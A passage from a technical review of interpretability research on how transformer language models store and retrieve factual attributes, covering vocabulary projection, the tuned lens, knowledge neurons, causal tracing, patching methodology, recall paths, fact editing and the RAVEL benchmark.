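The learned values were much more interpretable than the random ones. For semantic concepts alone, the share in GPT-2 was 24.9% for learned values and 4% for random vectors. Annotators found concepts in every layer, not only the top ones. However, the share of values with concepts ranged from 40% to 70% across layers in the 16-layer model and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. In GPT-2's lowest-scoring layers, the values were therefore only slightly more interpretable than random vectors.

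A layer's whole output is much harder to read than its separate values. When annotators examined whole outputs and ignored concepts made up only of punctuation and words like "of", coverage fell to 19.7% in the 16-layer model and 11.8% in GPT-2. Similarly, the 2020 study found that in at least 68% of cases, a layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. A "drinks" value in layer 8 is therefore one of hundreds of contributions that the layer may make at once, and their sum may look quite different.

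There is also causal evidence that some values do what their top tokens suggest. When Geva and colleagues increased the weight of ten GPT-2 values, chosen for the words they promote, the toxicity of the model's text fell by almost half. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined layers where the model's eventual answer became the leading candidate. The ten strongest contributions raised that token's score by 1.3 on average. When a leading candidate lost its place, the average increase in its score was 0.1, so the layer had mostly stopped supporting it but had not pushed it down. This counts against their earlier conjecture that feed-forward layers work by vetoing the leading candidate.

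### Why late layers are easier to read

The output matrix has one vector e_w for each token w. Apart from rescaling, the model scores w by taking the dot product of e_w with the final residual vector. That vector is a sum, so a value v with coefficient m contributes m(e_w · v) to the score, which is the quantity vocabulary projection measures.

For a value in the last layer, this direct contribution is its entire effect. A value in layer 3 can also affect the output through later layers. A key in layer 8 may match it and trigger a different value, or an attention head may carry it to another position. These later components read the residual stream through their own weights, which need not resemble the output vectors. Training requires the final vector to line up with the right e_w, but an early vector only has to be usable by later layers. Suppose that a value in layer 3 writes the continent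 of Paris along a direction at right angles to the output vector for "Europe". Its projected score for "Europe" is then zero, and its top tokens may look like noise. If a value in layer 20 translates the continent into the output direction, projection finds "Europe" only at layer 20, even though the model has held the attribute since layer 3.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine 12-layer models with 125 million parameters each and analysed the five that trained successfully. He converted what each component adds to the residual stream into token scores, then measured the angle between those scores and the model's final scores. At 0° the contribution points straight at the model's answer, and at 90° it gives the answer no direct support. Feed-forward contributions stayed near 85° through most of the model, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers.

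Oskin argues that early layers benefit from keeping their vectors away from the output directions. Attention averages vectors from different positions, so if they already held next-token predictions, it would blur those predictions together. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention mixes by 10° towards the output, which harmed predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he removed the mixing between positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. With mixing in place, a 40° rotation gave a ratio of only 16, because any rotation that large damages the model. The evidence comes from very small models and a single-author preprint, but the control isolates the effect of mixing well.

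In another experiment, he added a training penalty that pushed every layer's projected scores towards the final answer. The angle in the middle of the model dropped from 75° to about 13°. The six usable models predicted held-out text almost as well as ordinary ones, with a perplexity of 19.5 against 19.2 (lower is better). Vocabulary projection would reveal the answer in the middle layers of these models but not in the middle layers of ordinary ones. The penalised models worked differently inside, with very large feed-forward and attention contributions that nearly cancelled. Still, how early an answer becomes readable through the output matrix depends partly on training choices that barely affect prediction quality.

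### What the tuned lens changes

The tuned lens corrects the projection separately at each layer. It is the subject of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, which defines it as

TunedLensₗ(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

where Aₗ is a learned matrix and bₗ a learned vector. Ordinary projection assumes that all later layers add nothing. In fact their contributions may have a non-zero average, which the output step has come to rely on, and bₗ makes up for the missing average. Aₗ translates the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Training adjusts both so that the corrected reading matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible.

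In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the uncorrected projection favours some tokens so heavily that its average output over many texts differs from the model's true average output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removes most of this bias. On a sample passage, it gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the uncorrected projection gave none until then. The translator also seems to use information that matters to the model, since removing the directions that most influence its readings tends to disrupt the model's output.

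But the tuned lens doesn't solve the problem for attributes. Its translator is trained to predict the next token at each position, and the next token after "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of" is "is". A tuned lens at "Paris" could work perfectly and never show "Europe", while a probe trained on continents might read it easily. The lens is also trained on whole residual-stream vectors, so it may work less well on single feed-forward values.

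The near-zero agreement that Geva and colleagues found in layers 1 to 10 is thus poor evidence that those layers lack semantic content. They themselves suggest that the lower layers may use a different space from the output. Annotating the keys avoids this problem because it relies on the texts that activate each key and never uses the output matrix. The evidence for a shift from shallow to semantic patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that meaningful values appear late.

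### Knowledge neurons

A feed-forward layer that matches patterns and adds fixed vectors could also store facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts in a 12-layer BERT. They used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, each worded in several ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For every feed-forward neuron at the blank, they computed

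Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. They raised the activation from zero to w̄ in 20 steps, measured how steeply the probability changed at each, and added up the results. If only that neuron varies, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" counted a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a fact if its score was at least a fifth of the highest one and it recurred across different wordings of the fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and facts about different relations shared almost none. For the fact that Kuwait is in Asia, the search found one neuron in layer 6, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Most knowledge neurons were in the top layers.

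Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The reduction is partly a result of the selection method, because the attribution score picks neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Doubling is a more independent test. The small number of neurons also partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the required overlap between wordings until the average fell between two and five. The figure of four therefore does not measure how widely BERT spreads a fact.

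The concentration in the top layers is also limited evidence that those layers store facts, because the search covered only the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer. BERT may have gathered facts about the country in much earlier layers at the word "Ireland", which the search did not cover. The result shows only where feed-forward neurons at the blank influence the answer.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and found two neurons in BERT that tracked grammatical number. The plural neuron, in layer 10 of 12, appeared in every noun pairing with "these" or "those". The singular neuron, in layer 11, appeared in 93% of pairings with "this" and 75% with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several", less likely and most singular words more likely.

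Niu and colleagues conclude that the method does not single out factual knowledge. The grammatical neurons were about as localised as the factual ones and lay in the same layers. The grammatical neurons were also sensitive to which words tend to occur together. For example, suppressing the plural neuron reduced the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually appears with plurals. Switching the neurons off changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the grammatical and ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on facts by Yao and others, who used larger models and found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases.

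Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits facts by rewriting feed-forward weights. ROME reliably changed the model's completion for the wording used in the edit, but the change did not carry over to closely related wordings. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which can often be described in linguistic terms but are not knowledge.

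The criticism is strong against the claim that a few neurons contain a fact, but weaker against the claim that feed-forward layers have semantic content. A neuron that distinguishes plural from singular across many words carries a linguistic attribute, even if it also responds to word frequency. The Ottawa example also has another possible explanation. A model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, so editing one would leave the other intact even though both were stored facts. The failure with "tooth pain" is harder to explain this way.

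Tenney and colleagues concluded from probes that BERT handles syntax in lower layers than meaning. Niu and colleagues say their results refute this view, but the two findings are compatible. Tenney and colleagues measured the depth at which a probe can recover syntactic labels, while the neuron search measures where feed-forward activity at the blank changes the choice of word. BERT could represent a noun as plural in layer 3 and use that information in layer 10 to choose "these".

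### Feed-forward output, attention output and the residual stream

If feed-forward layers add most of a model's semantic content, probes should recover that content more accurately from their outputs than from attention outputs at the same depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses probes to identify a word's dictionary form and inflection from attention outputs and from the residual stream, in BERT and in more recent decoders. The probes were more accurate on the residual stream at nearly every depth. For dictionary forms in the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs.

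The comparison is uneven because the residual stream still includes the original token vector, while an attention output is only one layer's contribution. A word's dictionary form is often obvious from the token itself, so the residual stream would have an advantage even if the feed-forward layers added nothing. A study would have to probe the feed-forward layers' outputs separately to attribute the difference to them.

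*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compares the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at every layer by averaging each across all tokens and training the same kind of linear probe on all three. However, it summarises depth as an average of layer numbers weighted by the probe's raw accuracy, which pulls the result towards the middle. Suppose a two-way probe scores 0.5 (chance) in the lower half of a 32-layer model and 0.9 in the upper half. All the usable information is in the upper half, whose average relative depth is 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the accuracy-weighted average is 0.57. Subtracting the chance score before weighting would give 0.76. Differences in depth between components could therefore look much smaller than they are.

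Oskin measured feed-forward layers and attention separately. Over layers 1 to 7, feed-forward contributions were at an average angle of 84.5° to the output, and attention contributions at 84.9°. They diverge only near the end, where feed-forward contributions average 64° and attention stays at about 82°. When he divided the final answer's score among all the components, the last few feed-forward layers accounted for nearly all of it, the last one alone for about a third, and attention for almost nothing.

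Attention may still be essential to the answer. It could move the continent from "Paris" to the last position along a direction orthogonal to the output vector for "Europe", and a feed-forward layer could then convert it to the output direction. In that case, the direct score would be attributed entirely to the feed-forward layer. Oskin's result therefore shows which component writes the answer in output coordinates, but a different component may have supplied the attribute. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may also differ between his small models and larger ones.

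In one of several more direct tests on feed-forward activations, Ye and colleagues used a probe to predict properties such as sentiment from only a few neurons. It scored 0.827 at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.876 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same layers scored only slightly higher, at 0.846 and 0.879. But the words alone are a good guide to a property like sentiment, and randomly initialised models reached 0.798 and 0.837, so most of the score does not depend on anything the models learned.

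Ye and colleagues also used the RAVEL benchmark to test exchanges of feed-forward neurons. In the same two layers, the other attributes stayed the same in about 95% of cases, but the target attribute changed in only about 1%. The other attributes tended to stay unchanged more often in later layers, and they suggest that earlier layers may not yet represent RAVEL's attributes clearly. The same trend would appear if exchanging neurons had less effect in later layers.

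## Patching and knockout studies: where attributes are computed and retrieved

A feed-forward layer may add the continent to the vector at "Paris", but the model has to produce "Europe" several tokens later, at "of". To find which sites the answer depends on, researchers disturb the computation and measure how the prediction changes. In one kind of patching experiment, they corrupt the input and then restore one piece of the original computation. In a knockout experiment, they leave the input intact and remove one piece of the computation.

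### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a patching procedure known as causal tracing. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the vector at every token and layer.
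2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The remaining layers compute as usual.

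The effect of a site is the probability that its restoration recovers:

effect = P("Seattle" | corrupted, site restored) − P("Seattle" | corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts that the model could complete, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token helped most at layer 15 (a relative depth of about 0.3), where it recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt also worked in the top layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

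Meng and colleagues then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. In another test, they restored a whole vector but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They based the editing method ROME on this conclusion.

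The best layer and token to restore vary somewhat between facts, which the average trace does not show. With the best layer picked separately for each fact, restoration at the last subject token recovered about 11 points on average, so the best layer is not always layer 15. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive vectors are at "Mitsubishi", and restoring those at "Electric" has little effect.

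The role of feed-forward layers also depends on the model. Traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) looked broadly similar to those in GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers mattered more. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger difference in Qwen-based models, where early attention contributes more than the feed-forward layers at the last subject token. Results from GPT-2 XL therefore don't reliably show which component supplies an attribute in newer models.

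### How noise, window and score shape the peak

Causal tracing results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared random noise with token replacement, in which the corrupted prompt names another real subject, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 matched pairs of prompts and restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across several window widths, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

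Adding noise may disrupt the model's ordinary mechanisms as well as remove information about the subject. One test of this used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the smallest GPT-2 correctly completes with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they give it 58% of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to it just as they did to "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the outputs of the heads that normally guide them fully repaired the answer after replacement, but only about half repaired it after noise.

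Meng and colleagues had found similar traces with other corruption rules, but those rules used different noise distributions or added noise to an extra token, and none replaced the subject with another one. Replacement doesn't always flatten the trace, however. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, it gives a sharper peak than noise does. It also removes only the information that distinguishes the two subjects. If both are landmarks in Europe, for instance, the trace cannot show where the model represents that the subject is a landmark or that it is in Europe.

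The width of the restored window also affects the results. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one feed-forward output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. If layer 17 alone mattered, every window centred on layers 12 to 21 would include it, and a single important layer would look like a broad band. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring several layers together was larger than the sum of their separate effects, by a factor of 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. The layers may perform one computation together, or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. The height of the peak therefore measures the effect of the whole window and cannot be divided among its layers.

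The score can even change which token looks important. Instead of the probability of "Paris", researchers can measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
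|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the name and the logit difference to measure the effect, the middle tokens of the name mattered more than the last one. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement, the logit difference and single-layer patches where possible. Meng and colleagues used noise, probability and ten-layer windows for their feed-forward results, and for GPT-2 XL each of these choices tends to strengthen the peak at the last subject token. That position may still be important, but the traces exaggerate how sharply it stands out.

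### Three steps of recall

Causal tracing shows where restoring information helps, but not when it moves between tokens. To study this movement, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen pairs of positions in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the pair's attention score to −∞ before the model converted scores to weights. This made the weight zero, so the later position received nothing from the earlier one at that layer. They left the input intact and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

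If attention is blocked in only one layer, neighbouring layers can still carry the same information, so they blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly. When they stopped the last token from attending to the words other than the subject, the probability of the correct answer fell by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop came in later layers, in the middle-to-upper part of the model. This suggests that for "Paris is in the continent of", the last token takes in the request for a continent before it takes in information from "Paris".

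Some of the 60% drop is an artefact of position. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms these models whatever the token is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject but not to the first position, the largest drop was about 40%. The order of the two peaks did not change.

They next examined what the subject's vector contained before attention retrieved information from it. At each layer, they projected the vector at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. They counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's initial token vectors.

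To find the source of this enrichment, they set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This supports a large role for early feed-forward layers. However, Zhang and Nanda note that the first feed-forward layer affects GPT-2's output on any task. A window that includes it may therefore do general damage. Vocabulary projection may also miss attributes already present in early layers.

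To study the final step, extraction, Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. For feed-forward outputs, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the GPT-2 figure for attention to 30.2%. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector at the layers where attention extracted it, so attention does more than copy that vector's top-scoring token. In some cases, the attention weights link the subject to the answer, which suggests that feed-forward layers are not the only store of facts.

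The model thus works in three steps: it enriches the subject's vector, passes the relation to the last token, and uses attention to extract the requested attribute. This does not describe every prediction. In nearly a third of the GPT-2 cases, no attention output had the answer as its top token, perhaps because several outputs supplied it jointly or because feed-forward layers at the last token produced it.

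### The same attribute at different tokens

If the account is right, a layer number without a token is an incomplete location. Simplifying somewhat, it predicts the following for "Paris is in the continent of":

| Depth | Vector at "Paris" | Vector at "of" |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Attributes start to accumulate | Information about the request arrives |
| Middle layers | Many attributes, including the continent | The request, but usually not yet the answer |
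| Upper layers | Attributes may still be readable, but fewer later steps use them | "Europe" |

Replacing the vector at "Paris" with Tokyo's should have a strong effect in lower layers and almost none near the top. At "of", the pattern should reverse. The results at either token alone therefore don't establish the depth at which "the model represents the continent".

Another difficulty is that, in upper layers, the swap at "of" can have an effect by changing the answer rather than the attribute. It may replace the predicted word "Europe" with "Asia" even if the vector no longer contains the continent as a property of Paris. The entity token is a better place to look for attributes in general, because its vector does not depend on the request, but a study would still have to look at the right depth.

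### Several paths to one fact

Neither account establishes how many layers the subject must pass through. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 facts per model in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They first measured where the necessary processing ends. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, and looked for the lowest source layer at which the model still answered "German". This was layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as high as 15 or 20.

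These depths are lower than the peaks in GPT-2 XL, but the measurements differ. If the model still answers "German" with Merkel's vectors frozen at layer 5, those vectors contain enough information for the rest of the model to produce the answer, but not necessarily an explicit feature for German. The layers above may still compute part of the answer at later tokens, where nothing is frozen. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test in GPT-2 and found that supplying attention with early-layer subject vectors reduced extraction by up to 50%.

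Hochman and colleagues then searched for which layers below the endpoint the model needed. They used a second prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Merkel's vectors passed only through a chosen set of layers, and Gates's vectors filled every skipped layer. The search started with Merkel's initial token vectors and found the highest layer where inserting them still produced "German". It then repeated this step with that layer's output. In their worked example, inserting the initial vectors at layer 5 failed but inserting them at layer 4 succeeded, and layer 4's output could then be inserted at layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting set of layers a minimal path.

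On average, the paths contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the initial token vectors. This is strong evidence that no single layer retrieves a fact by itself. The evidence that paths skip layers is weaker in Llama than in Qwen. Only 33.1% of paths in Llama skipped any layers, and the average number skipped was 0.7. In Qwen, 78.6% skipped at least one, and the average was 2.0.

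The search could also find out whether later layers were able to take over. Hochman and colleagues removed the upper limit and let it continue to the top of the model. Because it always makes the largest successful jump, it pushes the processing into deeper layers while Gates's vectors occupy the ones it skips. It found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives used about eight and nine layers, and ended on average at layers 13.9 and 18.1:

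| | Llama, original path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, original path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Average layers used | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Path must also pass information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

The last row counts paths in which at least one layer must both update the vectors at Merkel's name and send information about her to later tokens. Roughly 15% of all paths needed correct information to leave the entity at layer 0, the first layer. This was unexpected, because the model is unlikely to have computed the attribute by then. Part of the lookup may happen at later tokens, after they receive information about who the subject is. Earlier research reviewed by Hochman and colleagues also found that some enrichment happens at the relation and final tokens when the relation follows the entity.

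In another experiment, Hochman and colleagues inserted the vector from the end of a path into all higher layers but left Gates's vectors in the layers below. The original paths failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. For those facts, the final entity vector was not enough because other tokens had also used earlier versions of it.

Meng and colleagues had placed recall at the subject's last token and conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. Hochman and colleagues' results are consistent with flexible storage, but not with a single location for recall. Paths may also differ between attributes. For example, recalling a continent sometimes required fewer layers than recalling the location of a headquarters, but the ranking of relations varied between the two models and between original and alternative paths.

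The alternatives show what the models can do under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use its deeper paths in an ordinary run. The depth of the alternatives also depends on the method. When the skipped layers contained a copy of Merkel's latest vector instead of Gates's vectors, the average alternative in Llama ended at layer 17.7, four layers deeper than with Gates's vectors. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting vectors from Gates force the model to compute the answer earlier.

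### When later layers compensate

Backup paths can make a knockout understate a layer's contribution. Suppose that layer 10 adds 3 to the score for "Europe" and layer 20 adds 1. If layer 20 still adds 1 after a researcher removes layer 10, the score falls from 4 to 1, and the measured effect is 3. But if layer 20 adds 3 after the removal, the score falls only to 3. The measured effect of layer 10 is then 1, even though it contributed 3 in an ordinary run.

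Hochman and colleagues recount precedents for this response. An earlier study of GPT-2 found attention heads that take over when similar heads fail, and in 2023 Thomas McGrath and others named the response the "hydra effect." Most research on the hydra effect concerns information on its way to the final token, whereas the alternative paths Hochman and colleagues describe involve processing at the entity. The similarity does not establish that the mechanism is the same.

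Redundancy between layers also affects knockout and restoration differently. If either of two layers can supply the continent, removing one has no effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run recovers the answer. If the model needs both layers, removing either one causes it to fail, and restoring only one doesn't help. Feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL resemble the second case, since restoring one output had little effect and restoring ten had a large one. The flow of relation information may resemble the first, since blocking it at a single layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference but blocking it across several layers did. If only one kind of experiment has been run, finding little effect at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is unimportant.

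### Does localisation show where to edit?

A natural way to check a claim about where a model stores a fact is to edit that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts the success of edits in GPT-J. They used 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of feed-forward layers in windows of five, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of several layers. They scored the edit by the share of the possible gain in probability that it achieved:

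rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. Many traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally target. Yet ROME worked well at its default layer, 6, including on facts whose traces peaked elsewhere. At that layer, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

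These percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion doesn't rest only on ROME's high scores. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, such as fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

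Their explanation is that a fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some, and an edit in another layer can override what the model has accumulated. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at layer 6 may outweigh information from layer 18, even if layer 6 never contained the original fact. Hochman and colleagues similarly propose that an edit succeeds because it intervenes at a necessary stage of the entity's processing, whether or not the fact is stored there.

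Later work gives another reason to doubt the inference from successful edits. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that exchanging part of a vector can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose a model represents Paris as (1, 0) and Tokyo as (−1, 0). The first number tracks the continent, but later layers ignore it and respond only to the second number, which is zero for both cities. A researcher exchanges the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and Paris becomes (0, −1). The second number has changed, so the output may change too, although the model never used that number to distinguish the two cities. Makelov and colleagues connect this effect to edits like ROME's and propose it as an explanation of the mismatch. They argue that subspace patching needs further evidence, but they do not reject all uses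 of it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) develops a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and describes a case where edits at random locations matched the effect of aligning the whole model. A successful edit at a chosen location is therefore little evidence of localization there unless equally optimized edits fail elsewhere. This one case does not show that all locations work equally well.

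*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates components that look up facts and enrich the subject's vector from components that extract the answer. It found that causal tracing selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, and that edits guided by tracing were less robust. This fits the three-step account, since a component close to the answer can strongly affect the output without containing the fact. The comparison depends on having assigned the components to the right roles.

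Tracing and editing results do not disagree in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several steps. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were almost exactly those where edits worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The match was much weaker in Dream, even though three localisation methods agreed closely in both models. This comparison ranks layers, whereas Hase and colleagues also examined differences between individual facts. Tracing could identify a good layer for most facts and still fail to predict which facts are easy to edit there. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a gradient-based search for a fixed layer that works nearly as well as the best layer for each fact.

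The layers that work best for training a model on new facts differ again. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) added small trainable matrices to either all layers of Llama-3.1-8B or a quarter of them. Adding them to all layers worked best for new facts, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and reworded questions. When only a quarter of the layers had them, late layers did best and early layers did poorly. In the same model, Hochman and colleagues found that most entities needed no further processing after the early layers. The two findings are compatible because the added matrices operate at every token, so a late layer can learn to produce the new answer at the last token without changing how the model represents the entity.

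## RAVEL: testing whether one attribute can be changed alone

Patching experiments usually check a single answer, so they can miss changes to an entity's other attributes. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) measures these side effects. Huang and colleagues test every interpretability method on the same task, finding the part of an entity's vector that carries one attribute. They swap that part between two entities, then check the model's answers about the target attribute and all the others.

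### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. A template is a prompt with a gap for the entity's name.

| Type | Attributes | Entities | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
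| Verb | Definition, past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

Some attributes have many more possible values than others. Texture has two (hard and soft), continent has six, country has 158, longitude has 317, and past tense has 986, one for each verb. The attributes also depend on one another to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent but not the reverse, and its timezone is a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, but both are numbers.

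Attribute prompts ask for a value, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Some use a data format such as JSON, and some begin with worked examples about other entities. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, mention the entity without asking for any attribute. In one test record that Huang and colleagues published with their code, the base is the attribute prompt "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source is the entity prompt "in what is now southern Vancouver". Without any exchange, the right answer is "Japan". If a researcher copies Vancouver's country feature into the vector at "Tokyo", the right answer becomes "Canada", but if the researcher copies the language feature, it is still "Japan". The source prompt doesn't mention Canada, so that answer has to come from information the model added at "Vancouver".

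In this record, the words "city to country" come before "Tokyo", so the vector at "Tokyo" may depend on which attribute the prompt requests. The vector at "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of" can't, because the request comes after the entity. For prompts with worked examples, we therefore can't assume that the entity's vector holds the same information about the city whichever attribute is requested.

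### Known facts, new entities and new prompts

If a model can't recall that Vancouver is in Canada, its failure to answer "Canada" doesn't show whether the exchange worked. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues therefore kept only the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities with 90 templates. The model's average accuracy on the remaining prompts ranged from 94.3% to 97.1% across entity types, so even a perfect exchange would score slightly below 100. For latitude and longitude, they accepted answers within two degrees. The filter probably favours famous entities, and a model may need more layers to assemble facts about obscure ones.

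RAVEL divides its data in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates in all three parts. The Context split divides the templates in the same proportions, with the same entities in all three. For cities, this gives about 15,000 test exchanges in the Entity split and 33,000 in the Context split.

A method that has only memorised which vectors belong to French cities could still do well on the Context split, because the same cities appear in the training data. To do well on the Entity split, it would need a feature that also works for cities outside that data.

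### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Suppose a researcher exchanges a feature F for attribute A from a source entity E′ into a base entity E. Let ŷ be the model's answer after the exchange, A_E the value of A for entity E, and n the number of attributes. Then

Cause(A, F) = P(ŷ = A_E′), for prompts that ask for A

Iso(A, F) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ P(ŷ = B_E), summed over every other attribute B, for prompts that ask for B

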